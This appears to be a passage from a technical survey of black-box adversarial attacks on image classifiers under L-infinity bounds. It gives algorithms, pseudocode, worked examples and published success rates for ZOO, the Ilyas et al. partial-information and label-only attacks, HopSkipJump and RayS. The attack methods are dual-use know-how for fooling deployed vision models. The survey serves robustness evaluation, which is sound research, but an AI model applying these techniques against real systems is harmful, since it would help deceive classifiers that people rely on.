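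Other zeroth-order methods enforce their constraints by projection. *ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) runs attacks in both penalised and constrained forms and proves that ordinary projection can stall an optimiser that adapts its step size to each coordinate. In its example, the search minimises −2x₁ − x₂ subject to |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, starting at (0.5, 0.5). A step that raises both coordinates equally leaves the permitted region, and the nearest permitted point is (0.5, 0.5) again, so the search never moves, although (1, 0) would be better. Weighting each coordinate in the projection as the optimiser does in its steps fixes this. An L-infinity box avoids the problem because its limits apply to each pixel value separately, so clipping gives the nearest permitted point whatever the weights are.

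Recent work still uses both constraints and penalties. *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (2025) attacks MNIST and CIFAR-10 models under a constraint. Each step of a Frank–Wolfe method moves towards a point in the permitted set, so the method stays inside the set without projecting. By contrast, the tanh substitution in *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (2026) keeps pixel values valid but does not confine them to a smaller box. In the penalised attacks of *Stochastic Regret Guarantees for Online Zeroth- and First-Order Bilevel Optimization* (2025), each change could range from −5 to 5. The L-infinity norm grew over time for every method tested, while the model's accuracy fell.

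### ZOO under an L-infinity bound

The clearest evidence of the mismatch would be an experiment in which ZOO fooled a model on nearly every image but few or none of the resulting images met the bound. The published comparisons come close to showing this, but do not.

Li and colleagues scored ZOO at an L-infinity threshold of 0.031 on several models, alongside their own attack, NATTACK, which draws all its candidates from within that threshold.

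| Model | ZOO | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 62.1% | 100% |

On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the L2 objective barely hurt ZOO's results, probably because such models can be fooled by changes so small that even an uneven perturbation stays within the L-infinity bound. On the adversarially trained model, NATTACK's lead over ZOO means that at least 31% of the images had an adversarial example within the bound that ZOO missed, so its failures on those images were due to the method. Both attacks failed on about half the images, and whether those have an adversarial example within the bound remains unknown.

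The zeros probably have a different cause than in the sought-after case, although they look the same. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a code that changes only at fixed steps. Raising a value by 0.0001 usually leaves the code unchanged, so ZOO measures no difference and has no gradient to follow. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes the same failure on XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, whose output is constant within each leaf. The updates of a ZOO variant there amounted to random noise. An attack that fails in this way may not find a misclassified image at any distance. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ZOO found no adversarial examples against its defence.

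Li and colleagues also left out two facts that would settle the matter: how often ZOO changed the label regardless of distance, and whether they clipped perturbations over the threshold or discarded them.

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, compared ZOO with a bounded attack that evolves a population of candidate images. With randomly chosen target labels on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 93.3% of images and GenAttack on 96.5%, at what they call equivalent L-infinity distortion. They had set GenAttack's bound to 0.05 to match the mean L-infinity norm of ZOO's successful perturbations, but individual perturbations could exceed that mean. If half had a norm of 0.02 and half 0.08, the mean would be 0.05 and only half would meet the bound. ZOO's 93.3% is therefore a misclassification rate, not a rate of success within the bound like GenAttack's 96.5%.

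Alzantot and colleagues measured AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that needs far fewer queries. On Inception-v3, its L-infinity distance at the first success was 0.75, compared with 0.05 for GenAttack and another bounded attack. That is 15 times GenAttack's distance, although AutoZOOM's L2 distance was only about 3.5 times GenAttack's. AutoZOOM can reduce the perturbation afterwards with more queries, but the researchers measured it before that stage and did not count how many of the final images would have met the bound.

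No comparison here gives both ZOO's misclassification rate and its in-bound success rate for the same model. It is therefore an inference from ZOO's objective that the attack can fool a model on nearly every image and still find few or no adversarial examples within an L-infinity bound. Croce and Hein found this pattern when they tested ZO-ADMM, a related attack, but under an L1 limit. These experiments also date from 2021 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models.

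### Where a penalty fits the question

A distance penalty suits an evaluator who wants to know how much change a model can withstand. In the linear example, 0.386 is the correct answer for the L2 norm. Scionis and colleagues used minimum-distance attacks to measure robustness across a range of bounds. For some pairs of defences, the one that was more robust at the standard ε was less robust at larger values, which a test at the standard ε alone would have missed.

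Penalised attacks can also do well at a fixed limit when the penalty and the limit use the same norm. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) tested Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack at four L2 limits. Its success rate rose with more binary search steps over c. With ten steps, the rate was within 1 to 3 percentage points of the best attack tested, but the attack required a lot of computation.

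Reducing distance is useful in itself if the attacker wants an inconspicuous image. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), a general-purpose zeroth-order method matched the 100% success rate of Square Attack, a specialised score-based attack, on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with much smaller perturbations. On ImageNet its perturbations were again smaller, but it succeeded less often. Square Attack had a different objective and stopping rule, so the results aren't a ranking of the two methods at any one bound.

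## Shrinking the allowed change step by step: the partial-information attack

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduces an attack that falls between ZOO, which puts no limit on distance, and bounded attacks, which enforce the limit from the first query. It starts in a box much larger than the bound allows and shrinks the box slightly at each step, until the box meets the bound or the attack runs out of queries.

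All their attacks are targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. If the attacker wants a model to label a photo of a cat as "bus", then the label "dog" counts as a failure. They considered three attackers with different access to the model. A full-score attacker sees the probability of every class, a partial-information attacker sees only the k most likely classes with their scores, and a label-only attacker sees only the names of those k classes, in order of likelihood.

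### With full scores, the search never leaves the box

The full-score attack starts at the clean image and needs a gradient, which it estimates from random noise. It draws a noise pattern u, adds a small multiple of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple, and compares the two probabilities of the target class. Over m such pairs, the estimate is

g = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [P(target | x + σuᵢ) − P(target | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

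Each pair measures how steeply the probability rises in one random direction, and the sum gives more weight to the steeper directions. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and used 50 noisy images, or 25 pairs, per estimate. The estimate is imprecise, but it takes far fewer queries than testing every input value separately, and following it is accurate enough to raise the probability.

The attack then moves every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the target's probability, clips the result to the box, and estimates the gradient again. With ε = 0.05, a pixel value can reach the edge of its interval in five steps. Because clipping keeps every image within the bound, the attack fails only when it runs out of queries before finding an image in the box that the model classifies as the target.

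### Why partial information forces a distant start

A partial-information attacker can't begin at the clean image. If the model returns only its top class for the cat photo, the attacker can't see a score for "bus", and adding noise of size 0.001 is unlikely to make "bus" the top class. The attacker then has no "bus" scores from which to estimate the gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a photo of a bus, which the model already labels "bus", and alternate between two operations:

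- Shrink the box around the cat photo as far as possible while "bus" stays among the top k classes after clipping.
- Change the image within the box to raise the probability of "bus".

Like the Boundary Attack, the partial-information attack starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original. But its measure of progress is the size of the L-infinity box around the original, which it shrinks on a schedule that ends at the required bound.

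### The algorithm, line by line

The attack's pseudocode, Algorithm 2 in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, runs as follows, with the settings used in the tests:

1. Set the box size to 0.5 and the decrement, the amount by which the box shrinks each round, to 0.001. Clip the bus photo to this box around the cat photo. Where the cat photo has a pixel value of 0.1 and the bus photo 0.9, the result is 0.6.
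2. Stop if the box size is no larger than the bound and the model's top label is "bus". Otherwise continue.
3. Estimate the gradient of the target's probability at the current image.
4. Reset the step size to its maximum, take a step along the gradient, and clip the result to the current box. This gives a candidate.
5. Query the candidate. If "bus" is among the top k classes, accept the candidate as the current image and go to line 8.
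6. If "bus" has dropped out, halve the step size, build a new candidate from the current image, and query again.
7. If the step size has fallen below its minimum and "bus" is still missing, back off: add the decrement back to the box size, halve the decrement, and keep the current image as it was.
8. Subtract the decrement from the box size and return to line 2.

As line 6 shrinks the step size, the candidate gets closer to the current image with only clipping applied. The attack therefore backs off only when clipping alone loses the class and none of the longer steps it tried along the gradient brought the class back.

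Clipping ruined most of the finished perturbations in Shirian and colleagues' comparison. Each reduction also clips the perturbation, but it takes at most 0.001 off any pixel value, and the next gradient step can make up the loss elsewhere.

Small steps require many queries. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions. With 50 queries for each gradient and at least one to check the candidate, that comes to about 23,000 queries even if no candidate ever fails.

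The printed pseudocode has two flaws that can break a hard bound. It leaves out the clip in line 4, although the paper's formulas project every image. It also shrinks the box after the last clip but before the stopping test, so a run could end with an image clipped at 0.051 when the bound is 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues also released source code with further adjustments, so their reported images may still have met the bound. But anyone who rebuilds the attack from the pseudocode should measure the final image's distance from the original.

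### How the search can stall

Suppose the target class survives in a box of size 0.08 but in nothing smaller, and the decrement at that point is 0.01. The attack tries 0.07 and loses the class. It goes back to 0.08, halves the decrement, and tries 0.075, and so on:

| Attempt | Decrement | Box size tried | Target class still in the top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | no |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.075 | no |
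| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0775 | no |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 0.07875 | no |
| 5 | 0.000625 | 0.079375 | no |

After n failures, the next box size is 0.08 − 0.01/2ⁿ. This approaches 0.08 from below, so the attack never tries 0.05, however many queries it has left. The image doesn't improve either, because line 7 restores the old one after every failure. Successive attempts differ only in the random noise in the gradient estimate and the slightly larger box.

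Whether the model is robust at 0.05 is a separate matter. Take an image with two pixel values, both 0.5, and a model that returns the target label when

max(δ₁ / 0.08, −δ₂ / 0.04) ≥ 1.

Raising the first value by 0.08 or lowering the second by 0.04 is enough to get the target label. Suppose the target photo has the values 0.9 and 0.8, so the attack starts at δ = (0.40, 0.30). The shrinking box reduces both changes until, at a bound of 0.08, the perturbation is (0.08, 0.08), which only just keeps the label. The gradient there points towards a larger δ₁, which is outside the box. The attack therefore stalls at 0.08, although (0, −0.04) fits within a bound of 0.05.

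A full-score attack on the same model starts at (0, 0), where lowering δ₂ already raises the score, and reaches an adversarial example in four steps of 0.01. If the score depended only on δ₁, no adversarial example would exist within the bound, and the partial-information attack would stall at 0.08 in the same way.

A different starting photo may help. From δ = (−0.30, −0.40), clipping alone brings the perturbation to (−0.05, −0.05) without changing the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, suspected a similar problem in their own label-only attack, where starting from an arbitrary image of the target class may trap the search in a bad local minimum.

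The search can get past an obstacle and still be very slow afterward, because the pseudocode never increases the decrement again. Five failures cut a decrement of 0.001 to about 0.00003. Getting from 0.08 to 0.05 then takes 960 reductions instead of 30, or almost 49,000 queries. An evaluator who checks only whether the search reached its query limit couldn't tell this from a true stall. Letting the decrement grow after a run of successes would be an obvious remedy for the slow case, but the search would still be stuck in the two-pixel example.

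### Replacing the score when only labels are visible

A label-only attacker has no probability from which to estimate a gradient. Ilyas and colleagues build a substitute by adding random noise to the current image many times and recording where the target class ranks in each answer:

S(x) = average of k − rank(target | x + noise)

When k = 1, this is the share of noisy copies that the model labels as the target. In a post for LabSix, the group behind the work, Ilyas and colleagues explain that the more adversarial an image is, the more likely its noisy versions are to be adversarial too. If the model labels 40 of 50 noisy copies "bus" and a small change to the image raises that to 45, the change probably helped, even though the label of the image itself stayed the same.

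Like any label-only signal, the substitute is informative only near the decision boundary. Deep inside the "bus" region, all 50 copies get the same label, so the gradient estimate is zero. The shrinking box probably helps because it keeps pushing the image towards the boundary, where the copies start to get different labels. The rest of the attack is the same as with partial information, including the schedule, which can still stall.

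Each score now takes 50 queries, with noise of at most 0.001 per pixel value. Each gradient takes 50 scores, so it now requires 2,500 queries instead of 50.

### What the attacks achieved in 2018

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three attacks on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, with randomly chosen images and target classes. They set k to 1, the hardest case, for the two restricted attackers.

| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
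|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The paper defines success as the model assigning the target class. By that definition alone, every run that starts from a photo of the target class would succeed before the search began. The stopping rule therefore also requires the box to have shrunk to the bound while the target label ranks first. A run that stalls at 0.08 counts as a failure, even though the model mislabels its image as intended. The 93.6% is therefore an in-bound success rate, and it is strict because an image inside the box with some other wrong label would not count.

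Most of the partial-information attack's failures must come from the method. The full-score attack found an adversarial example within the bound for 99.2% of its random pairs of image and target, so at most about 0.8% of such pairs have none. The partial-information attack failed on 6.4%. Even if those failures included every pair without an adversarial example, the search still missed one that existed for more than 5% of pairs. The two samples may not have contained the same images, so this holds for the rates and not image by image. Ilyas and colleagues did not report how small the box had become when the failed runs ended, so it is unclear how many had stalled and how many were just slow.

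The label-only rate is less certain than the others because it was measured on 100 images. Its 95% interval is roughly 83% to 94%, which includes the partial-information result. These results don't show that hiding the score makes the attack less likely to succeed eventually.

Hiding the score makes the attack take about 54 times as many queries. Dividing the median query counts by the queries per gradient estimate gives about 990 estimates with partial information and about 1,080 with labels only. The two searches took about the same number of steps, so nearly all of the extra queries come from rebuilding the score out of labels. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for one commercial image classifier, 2.7 million queries would have cost about $6,500 for a single image.

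*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gave the partial-information attacker the ten most likely classes with their scores. The target class then only has to stay in the top ten while the box shrinks, and come first at the end. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of images within a limit of a million queries, not much more often than the later version's attack, which saw a single class. It used 104,342 queries on average, against 24,780 for the full-score attack. The full-score average is more than twice the later version's median of 11,550, which suggests that a minority of images took far more queries than the rest.

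These query counts are dated. Inception-v3 was an ordinary classifier with 78% accuracy, and the box would probably have been harder to shrink against an adversarially trained model. Label-only attacks also now need far fewer queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares targeted ones under an L-infinity bound with budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries per image.

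## Moving inward along the decision boundary: HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, uses labels to estimate which direction to move in, and needs far fewer queries than Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack. It is a minimum-distance attack that starts from a misclassified image, finds the decision boundary, and moves along it towards the clean image.

In two later comparisons on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, HopSkipJump ended within an L-infinity bound of 0.05 on only about one image in five, even with thousands of queries. The original HopSkipJump paper had reported much better results on the same type of network.

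### How the attack moves

HopSkipJump grew out of the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues. Each step of that attack moves the image sideways in a random direction, at the same L2 distance from the clean image, and then slightly inward. The attack adjusts the length of the sideways move so that about half of these moves keep the wrong label, as one would expect beside a nearly flat boundary. It has converged when the inward steps shrink to zero, which can take a very long time. In one of their examples, the image was still getting closer to the original between query 42,213 and query 200,667.

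When a step brings back the correct label, the Boundary Attack throws the step away. HopSkipJump learns from it, because a direction that restores the correct label tells the attacker which side of the boundary lies that way. One round runs as follows:

1. Take a misclassified image. For an untargeted attack, this is the clean image blended with enough random noise to change the label. Use binary search between it and the clean image to find a point very close to the decision boundary, on the misclassified side.
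2. Add B small random perturbations to that point, one at a time, and query each result. Combine the answers into an estimate of the direction that leads most steeply into the misclassified region.
3. Take a step in that direction. In round t, the first step length tried is the current distance from the clean image divided by √t. If the new image has the correct label, halve the step and try again.
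4. Return to the boundary with another binary search, and start the next round from there.

The step in line 3 often moves the image further from the clean one. The attack reduces the distance on the way back, because the new path towards the clean image can cross the boundary at a closer point.

The estimate in line 2 is a weighted average of the random directions:

v = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

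Here u_b is a random vector of length 1, φ_b is +1 if the model mislabels the image moved in that direction and −1 if it doesn't, and φ̄ is the average of the φ_b. Subtracting the average reduces the random error in the estimate when the point is slightly off the boundary and most of the φ_b are the same.

Chen and colleagues start with B = 100 and increase it in proportion to √t. Their L-infinity version stops each binary search at a precision of 1/n², where n is the number of pixel values. Each search therefore takes about 35 queries for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. With these settings, 5,000 queries are enough for about 15 rounds.

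### Two ways back to the boundary

HopSkipJump has an L2 version and an L-infinity version, which differ in how they step away from the boundary and how they return to it. Here, x is the clean image, xₜ is the current point on the boundary, and ξ is the step length.

The L2 version steps along the estimated direction and then blends the result with the clean image:

x̃ = xₜ + ξ · v / ‖v‖₂, then xₜ₊₁ = α · x + (1 − α) · x̃

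The L-infinity version uses only the sign of each entry of v, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. It then clips the result to a box around the clean image:

x̃ = xₜ + ξ · sign(v), then xₜ₊₁ = x̃ with every change clipped to the range from −c to c

Binary search chooses the blend α or the radius c so that the new image lies just on the misclassified side of the boundary. The L2 version blends in the original image, which multiplies the whole perturbation by 1 − α, while the L-infinity version clips the perturbation to radius c. Both stop at the decision boundary instead of at ε, which neither update uses.

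The four-pixel model shows how much the choice matters. Its label flips when the four pixel changes add up to 0.15, and the bound on each pixel is 0.05. Suppose both versions estimate the direction perfectly and start from the perturbation (0.20, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), scaled down to the boundary.

| Point in the search | L2 version | L-infinity version |
|---|---|---|
| On the boundary at the start | (0.115, 0.012, 0.012, 0.012) | (0.115, 0.012, 0.012, 0.012) |
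| After the first step | (0.174, 0.070, 0.070, 0.070) | (0.231, 0.127, 0.127, 0.127) |
| Back on the boundary | (0.068, 0.027, 0.027, 0.027) | (0.0375, 0.0375, 0.0375, 0.0375) |

The L-infinity version reaches the smallest possible L-infinity norm in one round. Clipping worked here because the step had first moved all four values well past the final radius, so clipping left them equal. The L2 version keeps the entries in proportion as it scales them down, and it needs three rounds to get inside the bound. With the threshold at 0.25, where the box contains no adversarial example, the L-infinity version would stop at 0.0625.

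For the L-infinity version, the paper describes a per-pixel clip, but its printed formula sets every decrease in a pixel value to zero and subtracts c from every increase. Implementations should follow the description rather than the formula.

### The 2026 comparison

Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with newer label-only attacks in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), using 200 images per test and an L-infinity bound of 0.05. One target was ResNet-50, an ordinary 50-layer ImageNet classifier. Another was a CLIP model, which classifies a photo by matching it to text descriptions of the classes. They tested the CLIP model on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of objects in unfamiliar contexts.

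Two of the newer attacks, Bounce (2024) and TtBA (2025), closely resemble HopSkipJump. Bounce also samples random directions to estimate the boundary's normal direction. TtBA combines that estimate with the current perturbation direction and uses the boundary's curvature to detect when the search is stuck in a local optimum. RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) and its refinement ADBA (2024) don't estimate a gradient. They change every pixel value by the same amount and search only for the sign of each change.

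| Attack | ResNet-50, 200 queries | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 queries | CLIP, 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| Bounce, random start | 17.5% | 18.5% | 19.0% | 24.5% |
| TtBA | 10.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| RayS | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| ADBA | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 99.5% |

These success rates count only adversarial examples within the bound. The formula Liu and colleagues give checks only whether the label changed, but the low rates show that they also applied the bound.

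RayS and ADBA found an adversarial example inside the box for every ResNet-50 image, so HopSkipJump's 79% failure rate at 5,000 queries is due to the method, not the model. Increasing the budget from 200 queries to 5,000 raised its success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 200 images. Half of its successes at the largest budget took 149 queries or fewer, and the average was 210, so it found almost all its in-bound examples early. It did no better on two other ImageNet networks, where its success rate was 18.5% on DenseNet-121 after 2,000 queries and 17.5% on ViT-B/32 after 10,000.

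On the CLIP model, the rate rose slowly with more queries, from 25.0% at 1,000 to 27.0% at 6,000 and 40.0% at 40,000.

### A distant start

HopSkipJump has difficulty meeting the bound partly because it starts far from the clean image. Liu and colleagues measured the average L-infinity distance from the clean image to ResNet-50's decision boundary along several kinds of starting direction. It was 0.315 for uniform noise, 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.362 for a random image from another class. To meet a bound of 0.05, an attack that starts there has to shrink its largest change by a factor of six or seven.

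A closer start saves queries. Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, builds its starting pattern from the frequencies in the clean image, without any queries, and begins at an average distance of 0.078. When they replaced only this initialisation with Gaussian noise, the attack's success rate on ViT-B/32 at 500 queries fell from 85.5% to 70.5%.

But a distant start can't explain why HopSkipJump stopped improving. RayS started even further away, at an average of 0.518, and reached 100% on the same network.

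### Better results from the same attack

The HopSkipJump paper also reports results against a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. The median L-infinity distance over 100 images was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. So after 5,000 queries, at least half the images were well inside a bound of 0.05. If the attack's true rate of meeting that bound were about 20%, a random sample of 100 images would almost never give this result, but these images came from only ten classes and may have been easier than average.

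Chen and Gu had already found a much lower rate in 2020, with 1,000 images per test and up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Experiment | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019 | median distance 0.008 after 5,000 queries | median distance 0.017 after 5,000 queries |
| Chen and Gu, 2020 | 99.7% within 0.031, up to 10,000 queries | 19.9% within 0.05, up to 10,000 queries |
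| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 53.5% within 0.05, up to 4,000 queries | 21.0% within 0.05, up to 5,000 queries |

The three experiments used different CIFAR-10 networks, none of them adversarially trained. The two later comparisons gave consistent results on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues found a much lower rate despite using a looser bound.

Chen and Gu also ran a white-box attack, which succeeded on every image, so the failures they recorded were again due to the method. They argue that the earlier label-only attacks failed because researchers had designed them for the L2 norm and extended them to L-infinity without optimising them for it. They also say that HopSkipJump seems efficient on the most vulnerable images but ineffective on harder ones. This describes the pattern well but doesn't explain the results HopSkipJump's inventors reported.

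### Testing the explanations

HopSkipJump has L2 and L-infinity versions, and Liu and colleagues do not say which they ran. The L2 version could well have left a few pixel values far outside the bound, for the same reason as ZOO. But its perturbations keep shrinking with more queries. In the HopSkipJump paper's ImageNet tests, their median L2 norm fell from 9.75 at 1,000 queries to 2.30 at 5,000 and 0.84 at 20,000. As the whole perturbation shrinks, its largest entry should usually shrink too. In the same tests, the Boundary Attack, which minimises only L2 distance, had a median L-infinity distance of 0.234 at 5,000 queries and 0.030 at 20,000. An attack that minimises L2 distance should therefore meet the L-infinity bound late, but HopSkipJump stopped improving early in Liu and colleagues' tests.

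Liu and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump under an L2 limit of 5. It met the limit on 10.0% of ResNet-50 images after 5,000 queries, although the median L2 distance of 2.30 reported in the HopSkipJump paper implies a rate of at least 50%. Because the shortfall also appears in L2, a mismatch of norms can't fully explain it.

**Noisy directions.** A hundred labels say little about a direction with 150,528 entries. For a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

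√(2B / (π · n)),

where 1 would be a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. With B = 100, this gives 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet image. The L-infinity version keeps only the signs, and for an entry of typical size it would get about 56% of them right on CIFAR-10 and 51% on ImageNet, barely better than tossing a coin.

This helps explain why large images take so many queries, and it is consistent with the slow progress on the CLIP model, whose input images are larger still. But the original HopSkipJump attack had equally noisy estimates on ImageNet images of the same size and still reached 0.017. In Liu and colleagues' L2 test, Tangent Attack, which also estimates its direction from random samples, succeeded on 61.5% of ResNet-50 images after 5,000 queries. Noise slows a search, but these results suggest that it doesn't make the search stall at 20%.

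A search would stop improving in this way if it were stuck in a local minimum, a point on the boundary that is closer to the original input than the boundary points around it. Chen and colleagues proved that the L2 version converges when the exact gradient is available, but only to a stationary point, where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. Another part of the boundary may be much closer. Their proof does not cover the L-infinity version.

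With an exact gradient, the L-infinity version would stall in the same way on the two-pixel model that stalled the partial-information attack at 0.08. Errors in an estimated gradient could lower the second pixel value by accident and let the search continue.

TtBA's rise from 10.5% to 67.5% is consistent with this explanation, since TtBA includes a way to escape local minima. But it also differs from HopSkipJump in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The original HopSkipJump runs should also have encountered local minima on the same type of network, unless their images or starting points happened to avoid them.

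Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that they chose new batch sizes for HopSkipJump, Bounce and Tangent Attack by grid search. With the default batch size of 100 directions, these attacks never succeeded on budgets below 100 queries.

We can partly infer the batch sizes they chose from the query counts. HopSkipJump's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took a median of 59 queries at budgets of 80 and 100, 99 at budgets from 200 to 500, and about 150 from 1,000 upwards. Increases of 40 and about 50 would fit batches of 10, 50 and 100 directions, if at least half the successes came by the end of the first round. The same increases appear in their results for CIFAR-10 and CLIP. If this is right, the runs with large budgets used the default batch size, so the new settings did not limit their success.

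Rounding error is another possible cause. To keep the direction estimate accurate, Chen and colleagues make each random perturbation short, with a length equal to the current distance divided by n, the number of pixel values. At an L-infinity distance of 0.1 on an ImageNet image, a typical pixel value then changes by about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1. Most of the changes would disappear in rounding, all the queries in a batch could return the same label, and the estimated direction would be zero. On a CIFAR-10 image at the same distance, a typical change is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is large enough to survive rounding.

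This would explain how Chen and Gu could get 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.9% on ImageNet, but it is a calculation from the published formulas, not an experimental finding. It doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' low rates on CIFAR-10 or in the L2 test, where the changes should also survive rounding. If the problem arises at all, the attack's inventors must have avoided it in their own ImageNet runs.

None of these explanations accounts for all the results. The gap between the inventors' figures and the later ones most likely comes from differences in code or settings, because the same algorithm gave very different results on similar networks. An evaluator can check an implementation by running it on an undefended ResNet-50. If the median L-infinity distance after 5,000 queries is far from 0.017, a low success rate on another model is weak evidence of that model's robustness.

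### When the model is part of the reason

Chen and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained MNIST model. After 50,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump found an adversarial example within an L-infinity bound of 0.3 on 11.0% of the images. This is lower than its rate on ResNet-50 in the later comparisons, but much of the difference is due to the MNIST model, which was trained to resist adversarial examples.

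BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient, succeeded on 7.4% of the images at the same bound, slightly fewer than HopSkipJump, which saw only labels. HopSkipJump's result corresponds to an accuracy of 87.58% on attacked images, close to the lowest accuracy that any white-box attack had achieved against this model at the time.

HopSkipJump did far better at the same bound on another MNIST model, which was trained with defensive distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an earlier one. The attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Since the attack, dataset, bound and largest query budget were the same, most of the difference between 99% and 11.0% must come from the models.

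HopSkipJump may still have missed adversarial examples within the bound, as BIM did on at least 3.6% of the images. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, RayS found such examples much more often than HopSkipJump did, so even on a robust model, a low success rate can be partly due to the attack missing examples that exist.

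## Searches built for the L-infinity box: RayS and Square Attack

In the 2026 comparison, the label-only attack RayS met the bound far more often than HopSkipJump. RayS tries only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount, some up and some down. Square Attack, a score-based method, searches nearly the same perturbations and always stays within the L-infinity bound.

### Why search the corners

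A perturbation that changes every pixel value by exactly ε is a corner of the box. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the strongest perturbation for a linear model is always at a corner. Neural networks are roughly linear near an image, so the corners are a good guess for them too. *ADBA* says it has been proven that the best solution lies at a corner, but a network could misclassify only a small region in the middle of the box, away from every corner.

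In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a widely used set of bounded attacks, and found that 70.43% of the perturbation entries were at +ε or −ε. Some of the other entries may be smaller because the pixel values were too close to black or white to change by the full ε.

The figure partly reflects how the attacks work. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which sets nearly every value to ±ε by design, and gradient-based attacks tend to push a value until clipping stops it. So the measurement is good evidence that near-corner perturbations work, but it does little to show that adversarial examples are rare elsewhere in the box.

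Searching only the corners of the box reduces a continuous search to choosing a sign for each colour value, but a CIFAR-10 image still has 2³⁰⁷² possible combinations. Wang and colleagues go through the image pixel by pixel and try all eight sign combinations for the three colour values. One pass takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and would take about 400,000 for a 224 × 224 image. RayS and Square Attack use fewer queries by changing whole blocks at once, which works because neighbouring pixel values often need to change in the same direction.

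### How RayS searches

Let d be a list of signs, +1 or −1, one for each pixel value. RayS searches along x + t · d, where x is the clean image, for the smallest t at which the label changes. Every pixel value has then changed by t, so t is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. Any d that reaches the decision boundary at a smaller t therefore brings the perturbation closer to meeting the bound.

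Chen and Gu divide d by its L2 norm, √n, so their distance r is the perturbation's L2 norm, and its L-infinity norm is r/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.4, so a bound of 0.031 corresponds to r = 1.72. Code that compared r directly with 0.031 would reject almost every success. The ratio between the two norms is fixed when d is a list of signs, so RayS avoids the mismatch that can leave a ZOO perturbation far outside the box. Clipping to the valid pixel range cannot increase the L-infinity norm.

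The search runs as follows:

1. Start with every sign at +1, which brightens the whole image, and use binary search to find the distance to the boundary.
2. Flip all the signs in one block to get a new direction.
3. Query the image that lies in the new direction at the best distance so far. If the model still gives the correct label, drop the direction.
4. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find the new, shorter distance, and keep the new direction.
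5. After trying every block, cut the blocks in half and repeat. Stop when the distance is within ε or the queries run out.

The quick check in line 3 saves most of the queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* puts a full binary search at about 20 queries. Most flips don't help, so RayS usually rejects a direction after one query.

Suppose an image has four pixel values, all 0.5, and its label changes once δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ + 2δ₄ reaches 0.20. The bound is 0.05.

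| Signs tried | Effect per unit of distance | Effect at the best distance so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 3 | none yet | boundary at 0.067 |
| (−, −, +, +) | −1 | −0.067 | dropped |
| (+, +, −, −) | 1 | 0.067 | dropped |
| (−, +, +, +) | 1 | 0.067 | dropped |
| (+, −, +, +) | 1 | 0.067 | dropped |
| (+, +, −, +) | 5 | 0.333 | boundary at 0.04 |

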